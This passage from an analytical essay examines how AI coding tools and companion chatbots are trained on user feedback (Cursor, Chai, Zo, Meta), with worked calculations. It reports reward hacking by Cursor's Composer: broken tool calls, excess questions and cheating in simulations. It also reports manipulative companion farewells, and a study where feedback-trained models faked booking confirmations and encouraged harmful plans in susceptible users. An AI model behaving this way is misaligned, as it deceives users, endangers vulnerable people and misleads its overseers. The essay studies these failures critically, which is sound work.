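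The delay alienated some users. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A company can't confirm every report, since some will be wrong, but users who think nobody believes them have little reason to send more.

The last change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any harm, and released it on 16 April. During the investigation that complaints had prompted, engineers found the fault by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It had been in use for only four days, so it is unclear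 how many complaints it had caused. Anthropic now plans to run the broader tests whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

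## Cursor: training coding tools on what programmers accept

Anthropic found the faults in Claude Code only after programmers wrote in. An autocomplete tool gets feedback on each suggestion within seconds, because the programmer either accepts the code or keeps typing. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used this feedback to retrain its models several times a day.

Its autocomplete, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor shows the prediction if the model is confident enough, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trained Tab on whether programmers accepted its predictions. Tab was then handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model came out in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves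 Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Accepting a suggestion is implicit feedback, because programmers do it to get the code, not to grade it. Acceptance is a more direct sign of task success than a heart reaction or a return visit, but people usually accept code before they have run it.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor has become Grok Build. All the performance figures for Tab and for Composer, the company's coding agent, come from Cursor itself.

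### A price for interrupting

Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and often no model could predict what someone is about to type. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, dealt with this by withholding some suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used 11 features to score each moment, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion.

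Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

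At p = 40%, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.15, so it is better than making none. At p = 10%, the average reward is −0.15. One accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. For any other threshold t, the designers would set the rewards at 1 − t and −t. The company's real reward is more complicated because it also depends on a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and make more suggestions.

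Users' behaviour can't settle what the threshold should be, since that depends on how much an interruption costs. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time:

threshold = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand would take 20 seconds, and fixing an accepted suggestion takes 8, so accepting it saves 12 seconds. The suggestion is then worth showing if its chance of acceptance is at least 3/12, or 25%. If accepting it saved 30 seconds, the threshold would be 10%.

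The formula is hard to use because a company rarely knows these times. The researchers had Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, but their best prediction of how long someone would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They could predict acceptance much better, so they used predicted acceptance instead.

Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy when given these labels and 62% without them. Ordinary logs don't contain this information, so a good suggestion that is rejected because the programmer was thinking about something else counts as a bad one.

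### How the policy gradient works

Jackson and colleagues trained Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model, regarded as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method rests on a theorem:

∇J = average of R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a|s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward that followed. J is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise a quantity fastest. Training therefore makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the reward.

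Suppose that in some situation the model makes a suggestion half the time, and users accept 10% of those suggestions. If the situation comes up 100 times, the model makes 50 suggestions, of which users accept 5 and reject 45. The rewards add up to 5 × 0.75 − 45 × 0.25 = −7.5, so training makes the suggestion less likely. If users accepted 20 of the 50, the total would be +7.5 and training would make the suggestion more likely. The accepted and rejected suggestions already reflect the chance of acceptance, so nobody has to calculate it.

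The average in the theorem is taken over what the current model does. An updated model makes different suggestions, and the old log has no reactions to them. Cursor used users' reactions directly as the reward, without the reward model that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so it had to release each new version to get data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

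Training on what users accept would be risky for an assistant that gives medical advice. It suits autocomplete better because a programmer can ignore a poor suggestion by continuing to type.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same process, which ends with an A/B test of whether the acceptance rate has gone up. That test can show that the training worked, but not that programmers are better off, because the training also rewarded acceptance.

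### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and cover the same amount of traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The table illustrates this with an assumed acceptance rate of 25% for the old model.

| | Old model | New model |
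|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
| Rejected | 750 | 537 |

On these assumptions, programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before and over a quarter fewer useless ones. That is an improvement, though less impressive than "28% higher" sounds. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error and don't say whether they assigned users to the two models at random.

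The acceptance rate can also rise while programmers get less help. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the 52.9% of suggestions that seemed least likely to be accepted. Users had rejected 91.3% of those. Users had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions overall. Hiding 52.9 would have removed about 4.6 accepted ones, leaving 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 shown, or 38%. The acceptance rate would have risen by over two-thirds, while the number of accepted suggestions fell by a fifth. The researchers give the new rate as 45.6% and expect that to be an overestimate, which it is, partly because their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.

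Cursor's reward gives some protection against this. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, even if it lowers the acceptance rate, so the reward doesn't push the model to make only suggestions that are almost certain to be accepted. But it also penalizes every rejected suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a rejected suggestion may still be useful, for example if it reminds the programmer of a function's name.

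Rewarding acceptance can also favour short suggestions. Suppose each line a model writes has a 90% chance of being right, and users accept only code that is entirely right. They would accept a single line 90% of the time but a five-line block only 59% of the time. Under the simple reward above, the block would get an average reward of 0.34. Five separate lines would average 0.65 each, or 3.25 in total, although the programmer would end up with much the same code and have to stop five times to check it.

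Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 Python problems. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score the correct solution to each problem, cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring version was among the shortest fifth for over 60 problems, and was only the first token for at least 40. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the model didn't favor short versions. The researchers warn that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have affected what their model learned.

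This is a good reason for Cursor to include the size of a suggestion in its reward. The company hasn't published how it does so, or whether accepted suggestions became shorter. If they were shorter, programmers might have got less code from the new model even though they accepted slightly more suggestions.

### From single suggestions to whole tasks

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out a programmer's instructions by searching a project, editing files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round began with billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. The team converted users' responses into rewards, updated the model, and released the new version if its tests showed no significant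 decline.

Most of Composer's training still took place in simulated projects, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer's behaviour. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training couldn't replace simulation because people won't use a model until it is good, and without users there is no feedback.

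A simulation also gives clearer evidence about each task. The company can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If 15 of 16 attempts fail, the one that succeeded probably did something right. A live user gives the model one attempt, and if it fails, the company can't easily tell whether the answer was bad or the request was hard.

The live training improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates or the size of the test, but chance is probably not the main worry. If users normally keep 80% of edits and the gain is relative, detecting it takes about 7,700 edits per version. If a tenth of messages are dissatisfied follow-ups, detecting that drop takes about 147,000 messages per version.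 Cursor collects billions of tokens in each round, so it should have enough data for both.

The meaning of the improvements is less clear. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a keypress, because the programmer has had some time to try it. But the company trains on users' responses to edits, so both measures may closely resemble the reward. Cassano declined to say what reward Composer 2 used. The test would be more convincing if it also measured something the training hadn't rewarded, such as the number of bugs programmers later found.

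### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned at least two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by sending requests in a fixed format, called tool calls. Cursor's team originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer could never lose reward on a task if it made an invalid call.

Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A proper attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. Training makes proper attempts less likely and, because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls more likely. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. The designers had deliberately given Tab a reward of 0 for silence, so that it would stay silent when it was likely to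 be wrong. With Composer, they had accidentally let the model avoid a negative reward in the same way.

The team corrected this by counting broken tool calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and that part couldn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. This is often right, because a request like "clean up the login page" can mean several things. But the reward never made asking another question worse than attempting a difficult edit, so the share of replies that contained edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable. It published a chart of the editing rate but not the new reward.

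Meta's character team had the opposite problem. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, so training on those ratings would have taught the model to ask too few. In both products, the reward measured only some of the assistant's replies, and the designers had to notice which ones it left out.

### What the designers decided

Cursor presented it as an improvement that Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, but treated it as a fault when Composer made fewer edits. Both decisions are sensible, because programmers don't ask for autocomplete suggestions, while someone who gives an agent a task usually wants it done. This distinction couldn't have come from the rewards. The version of Composer that kept asking questions scored well on its own reward, so people had to decide that its behavior was a problem.

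Designers also chose the tests that each new version of Composer had to pass. The main one is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from its engineers' own work. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and comes with a much shorter description. The tests also measure code quality. Smaller sets of tests check how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

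These tests are a check that doesn't depend on users' approval. But their tasks come from people who build a coding tool for a living, and a beginner making a website may need different things. The company also wants a new version every few hours, so the checks have to be quick, which leaves experts little time to try each version themselves.

Small declines could also add up. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 144 releases in 30 days. If each version scored 0.05 percentage points lower than the last on some test, comparing one version with the next would probably not reveal the decline, but the total loss would be about 7 points. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal it.

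Designers' judgement had a larger role in the simulated training. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. While training Composer 2, the team noticed that the model was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using none of its tools except the terminal. The team added further rewards when it saw such habits. Programmers might have accepted working code despite either habit, so acceptance alone would have been a poor way to find them.

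### Would users notice bad code?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that the exploits are more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users will object if they don't get what they need, and their objections effectively serve as bug reports that reveal the exploit.

Cassano says that Composer sometimes recognised a simulated project and tried tricks there that it didn't use with real users. Some of those tricks depend on flaws in the simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. It found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the missing code. In live use, there would normally be no deleted answer to recover.

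But the company's two live examples are weak support for the argument. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the team was discarding those examples, so the annoyance had no effect on the training. Monitoring the editing rate exposed the excess of questions. With Composer 2.5, the company also caught the cheating in simulated tasks, using AI tools that monitor the model's work. Someone has to look for the problem whether the tasks are live or simulated, and a live user's reaction helps only if the company records it and interprets it correctly.

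Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition is hard to meet. Programmers can easily see that a button doesn't work, but they may accept code with a security hole or a function that duplicates one elsewhere in the project. Someone who can't read the code may accept anything that seems to run.

Suppose a programmer asks for code to import a list of customers. One version stops with an error when it reaches a badly formatted entry, while another skips the entry without reporting it. The second looks better in a quick trial because the import finishes. If users keep it 90% of the time and the first version 85% of the time, training on kept edits will favour the code that leaves customers out. This can happen because programmers are in a hurry, even if the model doesn't manipulate them for approval as models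 did in an experiment with simulated users.

Waiting longer would reveal more of these faults, but the training needs data from the current model. Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the company waited a month to see which edits caused bugs, it would learn more about each edit, but the data would come from a model it had since replaced many times. The company could still use this later evidence for testing, by checking whether versions with higher rewards also led to fewer bugs.

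Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make it easier to tell whether a feature works, but it may not help in judging the quality of the code, since a programmer who comes back to several hundred new lines will probably check each less carefully than a single line of autocomplete.

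## Chai: training a chatbot to keep people talking

Unlike code, a chat with a fictional character can't be tested to see whether it works, so the company running the app has to decide what counts as a good conversation. Chai Research has an app in which AI characters act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers assumed that people who enjoy a chat talk for longer and come back, and trained the system accordingly.

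The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open language model, further trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. The model is obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because they measured how long people talked and whether they returned a month later.

### Labels from ordinary use

Irvine and colleagues thought that paid annotators would be slow, expensive and not very good at judging how engaging a reply was. They labelled replies automatically instead, as 1 (good) or 0 (bad), in three ways:

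- **Continuation:** a reply gets 0 if it is one of the last K replies before the user leaves, and 1 otherwise.
- **No retry:** a reply gets 0 if the user presses a button to ask for a different one, and 1 otherwise.
- **Star rating:** Chai asks users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars. A rated reply gets 1 if it has at least a chosen number of stars.

Suppose a chat has ten replies and the user asked for a new version of the sixth. With K = 2, the continuation label marks the ninth and tenth replies as bad and the sixth as good. The retry label marks only the sixth as bad. Every chat has to end, so the continuation label marks the last replies as bad even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the chat. A retry is better evidence about a particular reply, much like the rephrased requests that Alexa learned from.

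The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a 1.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Chai first used the reward model for best-of-N selection, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot generates N replies, which differ because it picks words partly at random. The reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply.

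If the drafts are independent, the best of N is better, on average, than N/(N + 1) of the replies the chatbot might write. That is 80% for four drafts and 94% for 16, so each extra draft adds less than the one before. Going from four drafts to 16 made chats 13.6% longer but quadrupled the cost of writing replies. Adding one second to the wait shortened chats by 3%. Chai used four drafts for most of its tests.

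Selection can make a rare kind of reply common, though it can't produce a reply that the chatbot would never write. Suppose one draft in ten makes users feel guilty about leaving, and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. Users would then see a guilt-inducing reply whenever at least one draft is of this kind, which would happen 34% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with 16.

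### What made chats longer

Chai's standard A/B test lasted about 12 hours and compared the average length of chats with and without the reward model. Reward models trained on 12 million examples made chats 51% longer when they used the continuation label and 21% longer when they used the retry label. A model trained to predict star ratings of three or more lengthened chats by 9.8%, and one trained to predict four stars by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings were mainly useful for identifying the few bad ones.

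More training data helped at a steady but slowing rate. For n examples, the fitted gain in length was

gain (%) = 11.4 × log₁₀(n) − 50.3

This gives a gain of about 4% for 62,000 examples and 34% for 24 million, or 3.4 percentage points for each doubling of the data. The measured gain at 24 million was about 50%, but roughly 14 points of that came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model received. Making the reward model ten times as large added only 5 points.

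Average chat length is an awkward measure because a few very long chats could determine a test's result. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's chats had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. The number of chats with n messages fell roughly in proportion to n^−1.8. Calculating the average involves adding up n × n^−1.8 = n^−0.8 over all lengths, and that sum grows without limit.

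The researchers therefore averaged only chats of up to 100 messages. This made the figures more stable but excluded the longest chats. If a new version turned a 90-message chat into a 500-message one, the average would no longer include that chat, or any sign that the user had found it hard to stop.

### Longer chats and returning users

Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, with a separate group for each version. Its retention tests normally had at least 10,000 people in each group. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model. The last column gives retention on day 30.

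| What the reward model predicted | Chat length | Retries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, so a 30% gain could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The label that lengthened chats most raised retention least. Predicting retries hardly lengthened chats but raised retention twice as much, a difference well outside the margins of error. This is strong evidence against using length as a stand-in for retention, let alone for quality. It is unclear why the retry label raised retention more, since it didn't reduce retries any more than the others did. Perhaps the continuation label favoured questions and cliffhangers that got one more reply but gave people no reason to return.

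The paper's abstract obscures this result. It reports chats up to 70% longer, "which translates to a more than 30% increase in user retention". But the version that raised retention by 30% made chats only 16.8% longer. The 70% figure probably comes from a setup that needs more computing power, because combining the 51% gain from the continuation label with the 13.6% gain from 16 drafts gives about 71%.

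Chai's testing procedure could also have hidden the result. A new reward model normally got a 30-day test only if it lengthened chats more than the previous best. The retry label would have failed that requirement, and the researchers tested it only to see whether it improved retention in some other way. They report no retention test for star ratings, the only label based on asking users what they thought.

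The gain in retention does seem to have been more than novelty, because the advantage over the original chatbot grew throughout the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues take this as a sign of exponential decay, in which the same fraction of the remaining users leaves each day. But slower exponential decay would make the advantage grow at least in proportion to the number of days. Logarithmic growth fits a power law better, in which the fraction leaving each day falls over time.

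### Long sessions with Zo

An older chatbot provides more evidence that people who chat for longer don't necessarily return more often. Microsoft ran Zo, which had the persona of a 21-year-old woman, from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 users, counting a new session after 30 minutes of silence. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

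Brinkman and Grudin suggest that Zo's lack of memory may have been one reason. People who had confided in it found the next day that it remembered nothing. They also recognise that a correlation can't show whether long chats drove people away.

Averaging alone may explain some of the pattern. A person who has only one session, of 100 exchanges, has an average of 100. Someone who returns 20 times must average 100 exchanges across all 21 sessions to match that. The group with the longest average sessions will therefore include many people who came only once or twice, even if session length has no effect on whether anyone returns.

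The pattern also didn't hold for everyone. The 2% of interested users who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10 sessions of 40 exchanges, compared with 4 sessions of 18 exchanges for those who mainly wanted conversation. These averages don't measure whether the relationships were good for anyone, but a designer who looked only at them might conclude that Zo should be more romantic.

The logs did show that Zo's creative team was wrong to consider games and other "skills" a main attraction. The team released a new one every week, but people who mostly used them had the shortest and fewest sessions, and other users were often annoyed when they started a game by accident. The games didn't necessarily reduce engagement, because less interested people may have chosen them, but they clearly weren't what kept most people talking.

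Hostile users can also send a lot of messages. Over six days, more than 900 trolls sent Zo almost 200,000 messages in an organised attempt to make it say offensive things. Anyone judging Zo by the number of messages would have concluded that it was doing very well.

### Getting one more message

A chatbot can prolong a conversation by making it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion's reply was randomly assigned. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6.

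The increase came from people staying out of curiosity or writing back in anger, not from enjoyment. In one version, the companion described grabbing the user's arm, and a participant answered, "Are you threatening me?" Chai's continuation label with K = 1 would count the arm-grabbing message as a good reply because the participant answered it.

Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot's logs suggests that such labels can have similar effects on a model. Selecting replies likely to get any answer made the chatbot's replies more controversial and raised the share that were off topic from 11.5% to 16%.

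But Chai's own app did better than most in an audit by De Freitas and colleagues. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps and found emotional manipulation in 13.5% of Chai's replies, compared with 59% at PolyBuzz, the highest. Only Flourish, a wellness app, had none. This is some evidence that training for engagement doesn't inevitably produce clingy replies to goodbyes. The test chats were very short, however, and a language model played the user, so we can infer little from the audit about how a character treats someone who has talked to it every night for months.

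### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Training on heart reactions made Meta AI say goodbye too soon. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the assistant and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting. Chai's continuation label has the opposite effect, because it penalises whatever comes just before the user leaves. Neither heart reactions nor the continuation label shows whether the user was ready to stop.

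The heart-trained versions also gave more unsafe answers to hostile test prompts, with the rate rising from 11.4% to nearly 13%. Han and colleagues had added together the scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in another. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. A company like Chai could similarly count continued chats only if the reply respects a user's wish to leave. Designers would have to decide what counts as respecting that wish, because they couldn't work it out from engagement data.

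### Whether engagement is a fair aim

There is a good case for Chai's approach in entertainment. A story has no correct answer, and novelists and television writers also want people to keep reading or watching. Annotators may prefer tidy prose that bores the app's users. Irvine and colleagues argue that the point of a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining. Someone who chooses to return after a month has probably found something they like. Avoiding replies that users would ask to replace clearly improves the chatbot.

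The comparison with novels is weaker when the character is supposed to be a friend. A chatbot can plead with a user who is trying to leave, which a novel can't do. Many of the people who sought friendship from Zo seemed to be young and struggling socially, and some reacted badly when its replies were unkind. Users can also return for reasons other than enjoyment. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes companion apps that give users in-app currency for opening them each day, and others that express worry when a user has been away.

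Chai's experiments didn't measure wellbeing, loneliness, sleep, or whether people regretted the time they spent. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later measured some effects on users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that varied in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

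In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet these versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and the month of chatting had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health. The trial set the schedule, so it can't show who would have returned by choice. But it does show that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, and a company that tracked only return visits could mistake attachment for enjoyment.

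According to OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), a Belgian father killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and his widow believed he would otherwise still be alive. Eliza was a character on Chai's app. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan said it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because Chai had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

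One case can't establish what caused the death. The man may also never have used best-of-four selection, which Chai says it released in March 2023, the month the news broke. But six weeks of intense conversation would have counted as a success by both of Chai's main measures. After the death, the company's designers decided to add a message offering help when users discussed dangerous subjects, in response to a harm that its engagement tests were not built to detect.

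Chai continued to train for engagement. On its website, Chai says that in May 2023 it began using reinforcement learning to make chats less likely to end. It reports that larger models raised revenue and "screentime" by 25% in December 2025, but gives no figures for users' wellbeing.

Chai could ask users about regret without an especially large survey. Suppose 10% of users normally wish they had spent less time on the app, and Chai wants to detect a rise to 12%. By the usual sample-size formula, it needs about 3,600 answers for each version, or replies from 36% of a group of 10,000. The people who answered might not be typical, and those most attached to a character might report no regret. Chai would therefore also need to examine the very long chats that its average leaves out.

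## An experiment with simulated users: learning to manipulate for approval

Chai judged its chatbot by averages over thousands of people, and an average can improve while a few of those people are harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval could have this effect. They simulated the users with language models, because collecting ratings from real people after every round of training would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

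The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs up and thumbs down. They used four settings with 28 variants in total, such as gambling or hotel reservations, and about 128,000 opening prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the simulated users' average ratings in each setting before and after training, on a scale of 1 to 10.

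| Setting | Situation | Before | After | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide the failure |
| Advice on risky acts | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the risks |
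| Politics | The user's question hints at an opinion | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

### From simulated ratings to training data

A second copy of Llama rated each reply as the user would, except in the advice setting, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama wasn't realistic enough. Real users rate only occasionally, and the models were very bad at imitating that, so the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth. Out of 160 conversations, ten would get a thumbs-up, ten would get a thumbs-down, and the other 140 would not be used for training. The researchers trained the model on these labels, generated new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

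Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Shi and colleagues used on complaints about ChatGPT, needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Users who press a thumb have normally seen only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe a method that needs only that answer and a verdict of good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO does something similar with answers:

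penalty for a thumbs-up answer = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

penalty for a thumbs-down answer = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here r is the increase in the answer's log-probability since training began. The reference point, z, is roughly the average increase for answers the model now tends to write. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the penalty changes. A company can also give one kind of label more weight, which helps if that kind is rare.

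Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. If z is 0, a thumbs-up answer starts with a penalty of 0.5. The penalty falls to 0.27 when r reaches 10 and to less than 0.01 when r reaches 50, so training has little further effect once the answer has become much more likely. For a thumbs-down answer, the penalty falls as the answer becomes less likely.

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as DPO or better. Their main comparison split existing pairs into separate good and bad examples, so it didn't test how well KTO works with real users' rating habits. The choice of method probably mattered little to the experiment on manipulation, since Williams and colleagues got similar results in early trials by training only on the best-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably.

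### What the model learned in each setting

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever.

The booking setting is closer to ordinary use. The assistant tries to reserve a flight or a table, and the booking system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the user might not enjoy the trip, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error. In one case, it confirmed a reservation it had failed to make for a couple's anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant.

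The researchers made concealment easier by telling the assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. But they also told it not to give booking details after an error, and the trained model gave them anyway. A real couple would discover the lie at the restaurant, after their thumbs-up had entered the training data. The log already records that the booking failed, so a more obvious solution than better ratings is for designers to count a false confirmation as a failure, however pleased the user was.

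In the advice setting, users were undecided about whether to do something, such as skip their medication after an organ transplant. Another model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the assistant's reply. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The trained model left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

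The original model already tended to agree with users about politics. After training, it praised Stalin's use of force to a user who had asked whether violence was sometimes necessary.

Some of these habits spread to settings the model had not trained on. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Williams and colleagues report that the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings. Its average rating for bookings was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model.

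### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In all these runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, since many people with a drinking problem want help with it and would resent encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of user in this setting. Some were susceptible ("gameable", in the researchers' term), with stored profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others had profiles that described them as independent, and they rated sound advice highly.

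Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising the others properly. In one example, a restaurant owner named Mateo had shouted at his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as open to comments about his anger, the trained model offered to explore its causes. When the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model responded to the same message by telling him to shout more.

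Treating all users alike would have earned the model lower ratings. Training only on susceptible users raised the average rating they gave from 4.3 to 8.6, but lowered independent users' average from 6.8 to 1.4. Training on the 2% mixture raised both averages, to 6.5 for susceptible users and 7.1 for independent users.

In an online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. This is plausible, because a company that trains on a million rated chats would have 20,000 examples from a group that makes up 2% of users.

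But the model also needs a reliable sign of who is susceptible. Going by the average ratings above, encouragement gains about 4.3 points with a susceptible user and loses about 5.4 with an independent one. It therefore raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 5.4/(4.3 + 5.4), or about 55%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sign has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. This is a rough estimate, since KTO trained on the most extreme ratings, not on averages. In the experiment, the profile more or less stated the trait, which few real profiles would do.

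The researchers also tried less obvious signs, but in populations where half the users were susceptible. In one run, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said next. It often confused them, and 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with independent users. Weak signs would therefore lead the model to spare some susceptible users but harm some other users. These runs don't show that a subtle sign would be enough for the model to target susceptible users when they make up only 2% of the population.

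### Why the average looks like an improvement

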